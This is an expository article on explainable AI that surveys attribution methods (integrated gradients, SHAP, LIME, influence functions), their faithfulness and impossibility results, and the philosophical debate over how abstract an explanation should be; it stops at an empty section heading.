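# Concept-level explanations of AI models: from input relevance to shared concepts

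## What it means to explain a model's output

Explainable artificial intelligence is machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. A bank that refuses a loan on a model's advice may have to tell the applicant why, and a doctor who gets a diagnosis from a model will want to know the reasons for it before acting on it. Neural networks cause most of the difficulty because they produce their outputs through long chains of arithmetic on numbers that have no obvious meaning. The first methods for explaining them scored each pixel, word or training example by how much it contributed to an output. Concept-level explanation, a newer approach, accounts for an output through properties that many inputs share, such as "striped" or "has wheels", which is how people usually explain things to each other.

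### A network as a function

A neural network is a function that takes one list of numbers, the input, and returns another, the output. For a photograph, the input is the brightness values of all the pixels. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) write an image classifier as f: ℝᵈ → ℝᴷ, where d is the number of input values and K is the number of classes. For an input x, the output f(x) contains a score for each class, such as "cab" or "cucumber", and the class with the highest score is the model's prediction.

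The model computes its output in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The list of numbers that a layer computes for a given input is that layer's *activation*. Training sets the weights automatically, so no engineer decides what a particular number in an activation stands for.

A network can be split in two at any layer. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) writes this split as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns the input into an activation and g turns the activation into the output. Many concept methods search for concepts in h(x), but whether the model uses a concept depends on what g does with it.

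Many methods also rely on the *gradient* of an output, which is the list of rates at which the output changes as each input variable changes slightly while the others stay fixed.

### Local and global explanations

Researchers have no agreed formal definition of an explanation, as Samek and Müller (2019) pointed out in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Ross (2018) gives a workable one in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*: every classifier has implicit rules for turning an input into a decision, and an explanation gives reliable information about those rules for a given prediction.

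*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) reviews work in which people train and correct models by exchanging explanations with them. It uses a loan application to illustrate the main kinds of explanation. Suppose a bank's model approves an application. A *local* explanation concerns that single decision. It may be an *input attribution*, which scores each input variable (job, salary, age) by its contribution to the approval, or a *training-data attribution*, which scores the training examples and could show that the model approved this application because it resembles an earlier successful one. A *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour across all applicants, for example with the rule "Approve if Salary > 50k AND Age > 24".

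A user who sees only local explanations has to work out alone how the model behaves overall, and may come to trust a model that fails on cases they haven't seen. A global rule set is usually an approximation, and making it cover more cases adds narrower rules and makes it harder to read.

The same overview includes explanations that score concepts. For example, the model, or a part of it, first infers from the raw data whether the applicant is a professional. The explanation then gives the weight of that property in the decision, and this score is called a *concept relevance*.

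### Concepts and abstraction

Kůr and colleagues define a concept as a function c from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1. For "wheel", c(x) is 1 if the photograph x plainly contains a wheel, 0 if it contains none, and somewhere in between if a wheel is half hidden behind a hedge. The presence of wheels can help explain why a model classified the photograph as "vehicle".

Under this definition, a concept is a property of inputs, independent of the model. Connecting it to a model requires a second function, e, which maps the activation h(x) to a value between 0 and 1 that approximates c(x). But e may agree with c on every photograph tested and differ from it on others, and then the word "wheel" in the explanation doesn't mean what the reader thinks it means. Even if e matches c perfectly, the concept may not affect the model's output, because g may not use it.

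The standard example in computer vision is the zebra. A model might recognise zebras by their stripes, or by a horse-like shape on a savanna background. Both methods can give high accuracy, but people would say the model knows what a zebra is only if it uses the stripes.

*Abstraction* is the amount of particular detail that an explanation leaves out. Ross borrows an example from the psychologist Frank Keil, in which John gets on the train from New Haven to New York because he has tickets for a Broadway show. Two other explanations are also true. One is that he stepped aboard with one foot and then the other, and the other is that he believed the train went to New York. The first is too low-level to be helpful, and the second is too high-level. A list of pixel scores is also too low-level.

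### What scores on inputs leave open

Teso and colleagues give the example of an input attribution that highlights a red sports car. The highlighted pixels are the same whether the output depended on the object being a car, being a sports car, or being red. Ross's thesis opens with a similar parable. A father stands on a motorway bridge with his young son and calls out whenever a sports car passes. The boy says he has understood, then calls an old red Beetle a sports car, reasoning that all sports cars are red. Until then, a map of the pixels that mattered would have looked the same for father and son.

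Samek and Müller noted that a heatmap, an image that colours each pixel by its relevance, doesn't relate the important pixels to the objects or the scene. A person has to make that connection, a step they warned can be "difficult and erroneous". A heatmap also doesn't show whether two regions matter separately or only in combination.

Heatmaps can still be useful. Samek and Müller describe the winning entry in the PASCAL VOC image recognition contest, which recognised horses by a copyright watermark that appeared on many of the horse pictures. Organisers and participants had missed this for years, yet a heatmap of a single image can be enough to reveal it. The watermark is an easy case because it sits in its own corner of the picture and is easy to recognise, whereas redness and sportiness occupy the same pixels.

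More rigorous pixel-level explanations still have this problem. Some methods find the smallest set of input variables that is enough to determine the output, typically with a guarantee that it is enough. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) notes that researchers had applied such methods only to low-level features such as pixels, which often lack conceptual meaning, and proposes finding minimal sets of concepts instead.

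With text, the decisive concept may not appear in the input at all. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example. Researchers asked Anthropic's language model, Claude, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and traced the activations that led to the answer, "Austin". They found an intermediate step that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the corresponding activations for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The word "Texas" does not occur in the question, so a method that scores the question's words cannot identify the concept. The swap is good evidence that the model used it, although Anthropic cautions that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

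### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes, and *plausibility* is how right it seems to a person. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the example of a model that finds a cat in a picture. An explanation that cites whiskers and a tail makes sense to a reader, but the model may have relied on unrelated texture patterns.

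Anthropic found a real example in mental arithmetic. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. But when the researchers traced the computation, they found that one path in the network estimates the sum, another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. Claude described a valid way to add, but not the one it used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, but had to learn to do it in its activations without any such guide. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way language models are trained generally favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and that most evaluations of models' own explanations test only plausibility.

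Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness because researchers can ask people to judge it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, and different tests can lead to different verdicts. One common test deletes the words that an explanation highlights and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Sun compared three kinds of highlighting on this and other measures. Highlighting that links phrases to each other did best on most measures, but it showed a trade-off between the deletion test and agreement with the words that human annotators had marked.

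### Ranking explanations by abstraction

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) surveys methods that explain a language-processing model after it has been trained, and orders the types of explanation from least to most abstract.

| Type of explanation | What it covers | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | One output | Which words mattered most? |
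| Adversarial examples | One output | What would break the prediction? |
| Influential examples | One output | Which training examples influenced it? |
| Counterfactuals | One output | What would count as an opposite example? |
| Natural language | One output | What sentence would explain it? |
| Concepts | One class | Which concepts explain the class? |
| Vocabulary | Whole model | How does the model relate words to each other? |
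| Ensemble | Whole model | Which examples are representative? |
| Linguistic information | Whole model | What does the model use of grammar and the like? |
| Rules | Whole model | Which general rules summarise its behaviour? |

Madsen and colleagues say the order is approximate. Printing all of a network's weights would be a global explanation but about the least abstract one imaginable. The ranking also mixes abstraction with scope. It places concepts above natural language, although a sentence about a single output can use any concept.

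They warn that the more abstract types in the ranking are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less. This is partly because people want one or two causes out of a possibly endless number, so an explanation that satisfies them has to leave things out. Teso and colleagues accept for similar reasons that some unfaithfulness is inevitable, and add that faithful explanations often require a lot of computation.

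One method in the survey shows how severe the loss can be. Its developers trained a language model on crowdworkers' explanations of common-sense questions, then used it to explain another model's answers. The explanations were nearly identical whether or not the explaining model saw the answer. Madsen and colleagues conclude that such a system learns how people think about the questions and little about the model it is supposed to explain. In their example, a model rates "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" as positive, and the explanation is "unpredictable comedies are funny", which has no link to the model's computation.

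The warning describes a tendency, and the Dallas case is an exception. "The model went through Texas" is about as abstract as an explanation gets, but it passed a direct test on the activations. Abstract explanations need this kind of test because their readability doesn't indicate whether they are correct.

### The problem as stated in 2022

Ross wrote in 2018 that people and models would "need to speak a common language that permits abstraction". A year later, Samek and Müller asked for explanations that would combine many heatmaps into something closer to human terms. In 2022, Teso and colleagues observed that many attribution methods measure only the relevance of individual input variables or training examples, whereas people explain things to one another using concepts, which lets them express more. They called "how to enable machines to communicate using such higher-level concepts"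 an important open question and divided it into three narrower ones.

Concept-level explanations need a vocabulary of concepts that are relevant to the task and that the user understands, but it is often unclear which concepts those are. A loan officer could write a list, or a model could learn one from data. In either case, Teso and colleagues expect the first list to be too short. For example, a vocabulary might include "truck" and "wheel" but not "overloaded", so it must be possible to add concepts later.

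The overview lists some properties that could make learned concepts interpretable, without choosing among them. One is that a concept should resemble concrete examples. Another is disentanglement, which means that each concept can vary separately from the rest. A small experiment by Ross shows the benefit of disentanglement. In the training images, large white squares always had light backgrounds and small white squares always had dark ones. An ordinary network used both cues and scored about 75% on each of two test sets, one where only size predicted the label and one where only background did. Ross then put a network in front that separated size from background, and trained two models with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different cues. Each model was nearly perfect on one test set and no better than chance on the other, which showed which concept it used. Ross had to supply labels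 to get the separation, and the images were very simple.

Teso and colleagues consider detecting and repairing flawed concepts a critical challenge, because these concepts can damage both a model's predictions and the meaning of its explanations, and they are hard to spot. Suppose the value labelled "professional" in the loan model actually tracks the applicant's postcode. Every explanation that cites it will seem plausible but be wrong, and the bank won't notice the problem until someone tests the concept itself.

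All three questions depend on whether the explanations exchanged by the user and the machine mean the same thing to both, which Teso and colleagues describe as perhaps the most critical requirement. Research has moved quickly since then but has not settled the basics. In 2025, *Sparks of Explainability* still described concept-based methods as being at an early stage and said their progress rested largely on researchers' intuitions. Kůr and colleagues built their framework in 2026 partly because existing methods differed over what a concept is.

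## How relevance is assigned to inputs and training examples

Input attribution scores each pixel or word in an input, and training-data attribution scores each training example. Both estimate how the model's output would differ without the item being scored. The best-known methods date from 2016 and 2017, and they make this estimate in different ways.

### Three ways to score inputs

The gradient is a simple input attribution, since it gives the effect of a slight change in each variable, but it can fail badly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single input variable, x. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for any larger x. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, so x gets no credit even though the output depends only on x.

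Their alternative, *integrated gradients*, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that represents missing information, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance covered:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the model's score for one class, i indexes the input variables, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-variable example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance from baseline to input is 2, so x gets a score of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Software approximates the integral with a sum, which takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. The scores of all the variables add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. This is the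 *sum rule*, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

*Shapley values* obey the same rule. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the input variables as the players and call the resulting method SHAP. Let v(S) be the output to expect from the model if one knows only the values of the variables in the set S. With n variables in total, the score of variable i is

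φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs through every set of variables that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when one also learns the value of i. The first is the proportion of all possible orderings in which exactly the variables in S come before i. The score is therefore the average change that i makes, over every order in which one could learn the values.

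Suppose the bank's loan model expects an approval score of 0.3 for an unknown applicant, 0.6 given only the salary, 0.3 given only the age, and 0.9 given both. Salary adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. Age adds 0 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.6, the difference between the expected score for an unknown applicant and the score given both inputs.

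The number of sets doubles with each added variable, so exact computation is infeasible for images, and software uses samples instead. It also has to fill in the variables that S leaves out, because most models can't take an input with gaps. It usually draws their values from other data as if the variables were independent. This can produce combinations that never appeared in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such combinations distort the scores.

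Lundberg and Lee support SHAP with a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that add up one score per variable, only Shapley values obey the sum rule, give a missing variable a score of zero, and never lower a variable's score when the model changes so that the variable contributes more. Sundararajan and colleagues also gave a uniqueness argument for integrated gradients, but other researchers later found counterexamples to it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provides four sets of axioms that uniquely identify the method.

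These theorems don't establish which method is right, since the two can disagree even on a function as simple as f = min(x₁, x₂). With a baseline of zero and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller value, whereas Shapley values give each variable 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the usual axioms themselves tend to produce similar scores, so agreement between methods isn't strong evidence that they are right.

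Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple model to the complicated one. Their method, LIME, first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies of the input with random parts removed or greyed out, runs the model on each copy, and looks for the linear function g that minimises

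Σ over z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy of the input, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of the input the copy keeps. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) limits how many parts the explanation may use. Each part's score is its coefficient in g.

In one demonstration, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which is unrelated to either subject but appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them about atheism.

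Lundberg and Lee connected LIME to SHAP by proving that LIME's regression returns Shapley values when it uses one particular choice of weights π and no penalty Ω. This gave them a faster way to estimate the values, called Kernel SHAP. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes Kernel SHAP as widely adopted. It also places all three methods in a common framework, in which each approximates the model near the input with a simpler function. The methods differ in which nearby inputs they consider and in how they measure the error.

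### A vertical bar in four pixels

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the presence or absence of patches can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone is a property of the whole picture, and the explanation lists only patches.

A much smaller image, with four pixels, illustrates the same problem numerically. Pixel a is above c in the left column, and b is above d in the right. White pixels have the value 1 and black pixels 0. The model outputs max(ac, bd), which is 1 when at least one column is entirely white, so it detects vertical bars.

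Suppose the left column is white, the right column is black, and the baseline is all zeros. Revealing only a or only c leaves the output at 0, and revealing the other then raises it to 1. Each is revealed second in half of all orderings, so both get a Shapley value of 0.5. Pixels b and d match the baseline, so they get 0. Integrated gradients gives the same scores. If the white column is on the right instead, b and d get 0.5 each.

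| Image | a | b | c | d | Presence of "vertical bar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left bar | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Right bar | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The reason for the model's output is the same in both images, yet no pixel has a score above zero in both. Averaging the lists to get a more global explanation is worse, because every pixel gets 0.25 and the bar is no longer visible.

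Someone who looks at the two heatmaps separately will probably recognise a bar in each, but it isn't safe to conclude from this that the model detects bars either. The model (a + b + c + d)/2 measures only brightness, yet it gets exactly the same relevance scores on these two images as the model that does detect bars. It would also output 1 for a horizontal bar. The viewer supplies the word "bar" in both cases, and it is correct for only one of the models.

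Methods that score pairs of variables would distinguish the two models, because a and c interact in the bar detector but not in the brightness model. However, these methods would assign relevance to the pair (a, c) in one image and to (b, d) in the other, with no score for what the two pairs have in common.

### Tests of input attributions

Even an attribution that doesn't use concepts should at least depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network on them. A heatmap that barely changes in these tests can't explain what the original network learned.

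Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without any training.

The result for integrated gradients was less clear. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised many layers, but the signs of the scores changed almost at once, so pixels that had counted for the class could now count against it. The formula helps explain why the outline remained, because it multiplies the averaged gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a black baseline, the picture is therefore a factor in the heatmap, and a viewer can easily mistake its shapes for evidence of what the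 network used.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the sanity checks depends on the data. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. The original failures therefore don't reliably rank methods, but they are still good evidence that a convincing heatmap may contain little information about the model.

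*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a theorem about what users can infer from the scores. People often want to know what would happen if a variable changed a little, such as whether a higher salary would improve an applicant's chances or whether a diagnosis responds to a watermark on the X-ray.

The theorem covers every method that obeys the sum rule and is *linear*. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per variable, then each variable's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. There are two main assumptions:

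- The variable can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Now take any rule for deciding between two possible behaviours from the scores, such as "a positive score means that an increase will help". Its *sensitivity* is the probability of detecting a behaviour that is present, and its *specificity* is the probability of not reporting one that is absent, each for the worst case among the possible models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

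specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the model and tosses a coin does equally well.

With one variable, for example, the sum rule forces the score to equal f(x) − f(x′). Suppose the loan model gives 0.2 at a baseline salary of 30,000 and 0.8 at the applicant's salary of 60,000. The salary's score is 0.6 whether the model's output is rising or falling at 60,000. If it is falling, a small raise would hurt the application despite the positive score.

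A worst-case theorem might matter little for ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting the better direction of change and at finding variables that the output was sensitive to. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

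Despite the theorem, attributions identify linear models correctly, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. A user can also query the model directly, changing the variable many times and recording the output. This works but can take many runs. In one example with ten pixels, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect over 90% of the cases where the model is sensitive to them, with no false alarms. The scores are also still a valid way to divide up the difference from a baseline, though many users want to know something else. Since the proof doesn't depend on the inputs being pixels, Shapley values computed over concepts would have the same weakness wherever the theorem's assumptions hold.

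### Inputs that already have a meaning

A column in a table usually means something by itself, whereas a pixel does not. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Match*, use this difference to defend attribution in medicine, where critics had questioned whether such explanations belong in guidelines. An explanation has a *semantic match* if it captures what a person takes it to mean. If a risk model gives its highest score to systolic blood pressure, a clinician knows what the score refers to and can object, for instance because the patient's medication explains the reading. A clinician can't do this with a highlighted kidney shape in a scan, because nobody knows whether the model recognized a kidney.

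For patterns in groups of inputs, they propose a test with two questions. If someone thinks that a heatmap highlights an animal's tail, the first question is whether all the cases that produce a similar explanation involve a tail, and the second is whether all the cases that involve a tail produce a similar explanation. They left running the test to later work, but the four-pixel model is small enough to check by hand. Left and right bars are both vertical bars, but their heatmaps have nothing in common, so "vertical bar" fails on the second question.

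The defence is convincing for single columns, but not for everything in a table. A disease type that depends on glucose and body mass index together has no column of its own, so it is in the same position as the bar. Cinà and colleagues put text somewhere in the middle, because some words have a meaning by themselves and others only in context. They also stress that a score with a clear meaning can still be unfaithful to the model.

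When two features are correlated, equally accurate models may rely on different ones, so relevance rankings that are faithful to each model must differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking can be both faithful and stable when features are collinear. For example, after a hospital retrains its risk model, a different measurement could rank first even though the patients and the model's accuracy have not changed.

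### Scoring training examples

The aim of training-data attribution is to determine what a model would have done if a particular example had been missing from its training. The direct method is to remove the example, retrain and compare the two models, but this takes a full training run for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics, calculating what would happen if one example counted very slightly more in training.

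Let L(z) be the model's loss, or error, on a training example z, and L(t) its loss on the test case t that needs explaining. The influence of z on t is

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Both gradients are taken with respect to the model's weights rather than its inputs. ∇L(z) describes how training on z would shift the weights, and ∇L(t) describes how a shift in the weights would change the loss on t. The inverse of the *Hessian* H stands between them in the formula. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse accounts for how much a shift in each direction would raise the loss on the other examples. A negative I(z, t) means that giving z more weight in training would reduce the loss on t. Removing z from a set of n examples changes the loss on t by about −I(z, t)/n.

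On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, these predictions closely matched the results of removing examples and retraining. They also picked out examples that a search for similar images would miss, including a picture of a 7 that made the model less likely to recognise another 7.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, which isn't true of large neural networks. The Hessian is also far too big to compute, since it has a row and a column for every weight. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists the main ways around these problems: approximating the Hessian, compressing the gradients, and following the model through its training. Some researchers instead retrain models on random subsets of the data and estimate each example's effect from the results.

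*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian by breaking it into manageable blocks, to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) store gradients in compressed form and report results for up to 3.8 million training examples and models with up to 70 billion parameters. Researchers can now also use software libraries such as Bergson and *dattri-LLM* (2026).

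The accuracy of influence estimates is still in doubt at larger scale. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effect of actually removing or reweighting the training data.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether high-scoring training examples have the property that matters. They trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For test cases that only the fully trained model got right, they counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences were among those withheld from the other model.

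The results varied widely. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern. The figure was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", although a standard keyword search found the reflexives perfectly. With a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both.

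Many of the other sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "himself" after "the boy", because it also links a male noun to a male pronoun. But the method outputs only each sentence and its score, so the reader has to work out what the sentence shares with the test case, which could be the grammar, the topic or the word "boy". A training sentence is easier to read than a pixel, but the list doesn't include concepts such as agreement between nouns and pronouns.

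Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem in *Concept Influence*. They argue that starting from a single test case favours training examples with similar wording, so they replace ∇L(t) with the gradient of the model's activation along a *concept vector*, a direction in a layer's activations that stands for a concept such as "evil". The scores then estimate how much each training example strengthens that concept.

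They fine-tuned a language model on four datasets in which half of the examples contained things like bad medical advice or insecure code. They then filtered the data by score, retrained the model and measured how "evil" its answers were. Their method did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. A much simpler version, which only measures how far an example's activation points along the vector, was about 20 times faster and often nearly as good as ordinary influence functions. Both versions require someone to supply the concept first, and the result is still a ranking of examples.

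### One attribution problem

Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers should treat input attribution, training-data attribution and the scoring of a network's internal components as a single problem. All three divide responsibility for an output among a set of elements, which may be parts of the input, training examples or components, and they use the same techniques.

| Technique | Input variables | Training examples | Network components |
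|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or change an item | Shapley values | Retraining without an example | Replacing an activation |
| Use gradients | Integrated gradients | Influence functions | Estimating the effect of a replacement from gradients |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Linear model of the effect of training subsets | Linear model of the effect of removing components |

Anthropic's swap of Texas for California belongs in the top right cell. According to Zhang and colleagues, the three fields also share their main difficulties: heavy computation, results that vary from run to run, and a lack of agreed tests. They acknowledge the opposing view that each field has benefited from developing separately, with its own goals. For example, people who score training data often want to select better data, and they compare their methods with other ways of selecting it.

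The case for shared techniques is strong, and it also shows that the arithmetic doesn't determine the level of an explanation. The same formula for Shapley values can divide credit among pixels, training examples or neurons. It could also do so for concepts, if someone has chosen the concepts and can measure them in the model.

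## How people choose the level of detail in an explanation

Anyone who chooses the concepts for an explanation also chooses how much detail to leave out. Teso and colleagues pointed out that people explain things with concepts, which suggests that people prefer higher-level explanations. Philosophers have debated when a higher level is better, and psychologists have tested which level people prefer. People favour coarse descriptions of general patterns when the missing detail wouldn't help them, but they often prefer detailed explanations of single events.

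### A pigeon that pecks at red

The standard example comes from a 1992 paper by the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon has learned to peck at red targets and no others. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. The explanations "because the target was scarlet" and "because the target was red" are both true, but the second seems better because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target.

Another philosopher, James Woodward, judges causal claims by two properties that bear on this choice. *Proportionality* is the extent to which a claim describes the cause at the level of detail most useful for predicting when the effect will and won't occur. "Red" is the right level for Yablo's pigeon, but it would be too coarse for a pigeon that pecked only at scarlet. *Stability* is the extent to which a causal relationship continues to hold when conditions that the claim doesn't mention change. An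 explanation can omit conditions that don't affect whether the relationship holds. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is stable because it holds for people in very different circumstances. Woodward's example of an unstable claim is that a mutation linked to dyslexia prevents people from learning to read, which is true only where dyslexic children get no help.

Leaving out detail saves time, and some philosophers think it can also make an explanation better. Michael Strevens distinguishes factors that influence an event from factors that make a difference to whether it happens. The moon's gravity slightly affects an apple falling from a tree, but the apple takes about two seconds to land with or without it, so the moon doesn't belong in the explanation. Alan Garfinkel worries that too much detail makes an explanation fragile. Suppose rabbits are scarce because foxes had a good year. An explanation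 that traced every fox's movements would no longer apply if one fox had taken another path, yet the rabbits would have been just as scarce. It would also be less useful to someone who wants to prevent another shortage.

Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that proportionality can't justify the preference for "red". On Woodward's account, a cause is a variable with at least two values, and changing its value changes the effect. Proportionality requires each value of the cause to go with a different value of the effect. The pair "red or not red" satisfies this, since the pigeon pecks in one case and not in the other. But "scarlet or cyan" satisfies it just as well, so proportionality gives no reason to choose the higher level.

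Requiring the values to cover every way the effect might occur or fail to occur would exclude "scarlet or cyan", but Franklin-Hall shows that it would also make the explanation too broad. A real pigeon might also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. The best cause would then be "a red target, or food, or tickling, or electrical stimulation", which covers more cases than "red" but barely explains why the pigeon pecked this time. Similarly, the rabbits would be scarce because of foxes, a flood, hunters, influenza or an earthquake.

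Preferring stable causes, which depend on fewer background conditions, does not rule out the longer cause. Red targets work only if there is enough light, and food may work only if the air carries its smell, but one can write each condition into the cause itself, as in "a red target in good light, or food in moving air". The resulting claim is perfectly stable and even less like anything a scientist would say. Franklin-Hall concludes that there must be a further limit on which variables may appear in an explanation. It might come from metaphysics, if some properties are more natural than others, or from human interests, such as what people can change.

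### Compression and the value of information

Kinney and Lombrozo propose in *Building compressed causal models of the world* (2024) that human interests help set the level of detail. In their theory, people like compressed causal models, with few variables and distinctions, but don't like to lose information that would help them make a decision.

They measure how much a set of causal variables C tells us about an effect E with the *causal mutual information*:

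CMI(C, E) = Σ over c and e of q(c) × p(e | do(c)) × log₂ [ p(e | do(c)) / p(e) ]

Here q(c) is the probability that someone sets the cause to the value c, p(e | do(c)) is the probability of the outcome e when they do, and p(e) is the overall probability of e. The result is in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If Ĉ is a compressed version of C, in which some values have been merged, the *information loss* is

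L = CMI(C, E) − CMI(Ĉ, E)

Suppose a quarter of the pigeon's targets are scarlet, a quarter are other shades of red, and half are not red. If the pigeon pecks at every red target, it pecks half the time, so p(peck) is 0.5. Once we know the colour, the outcome is certain, so every logarithm in the sum is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 and the total is 1 bit. Merging scarlet with the other reds leaves the outcome just as certain, so the total is still 1 bit and the loss is zero.

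A pigeon that pecks only at scarlet has a p(peck) of 0.25. With all three colour categories, the sum is 0.25 × log₂(1/0.25) + 0.75 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.81 bits. If we merge the reds, the pigeon pecks at a red target only half the time, and the sum falls by 0.5 bits, to 0.31.

| Description of the target | Pigeon that pecks at any red | Pigeon that pecks only at scarlet |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet, other red or not red | 1.00 bits | 0.81 bits |
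| Red or not red | 1.00 bits (no loss) | 0.31 bits (loss 0.50) |
| Scarlet or not scarlet | 0.31 bits (loss 0.69) | 0.81 bits (no loss) |

The same formula can be used to measure stability, by removing a background variable instead of merging values. The relationship is stable if the remaining variables give almost as much information about the effect as before.

This answers half of Franklin-Hall's objection. "Scarlet or cyan" leaves out most colours, so it isn't a compressed version of the full range and never enters the comparison. But "red, or food, or tickling, or electrical stimulation" compresses a model that has a separate variable for each of these, and it loses no information about pecking, so a preference for compression would still favour it. Kinney and Lombrozo avoid the problem in practice by comparing models built from ordinary variables such as temperature and humidity, but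 someone has to supply those variables first.

The other part of the theory is about decisions. The value of information is how much better someone can expect to do by observing certain variables before acting. The *value of lost information* is the value of observing the detailed variables minus the value of observing the compressed ones.

Suppose someone wins £1 for correctly guessing whether the scarlet-only pigeon will peck. If they see the exact shade, they always win. If they know only whether the target is red, they win every time it isn't and half the time it is, which averages 75p. But they would also average 75p by always guessing "no peck", so knowing whether the target is red is worth nothing in this bet, and knowing the exact shade is worth 25p. For the pigeon that pecks at any red, the exact shade adds nothing, because knowing whether the target is red is enough to win every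 time.

### Six studies of compression

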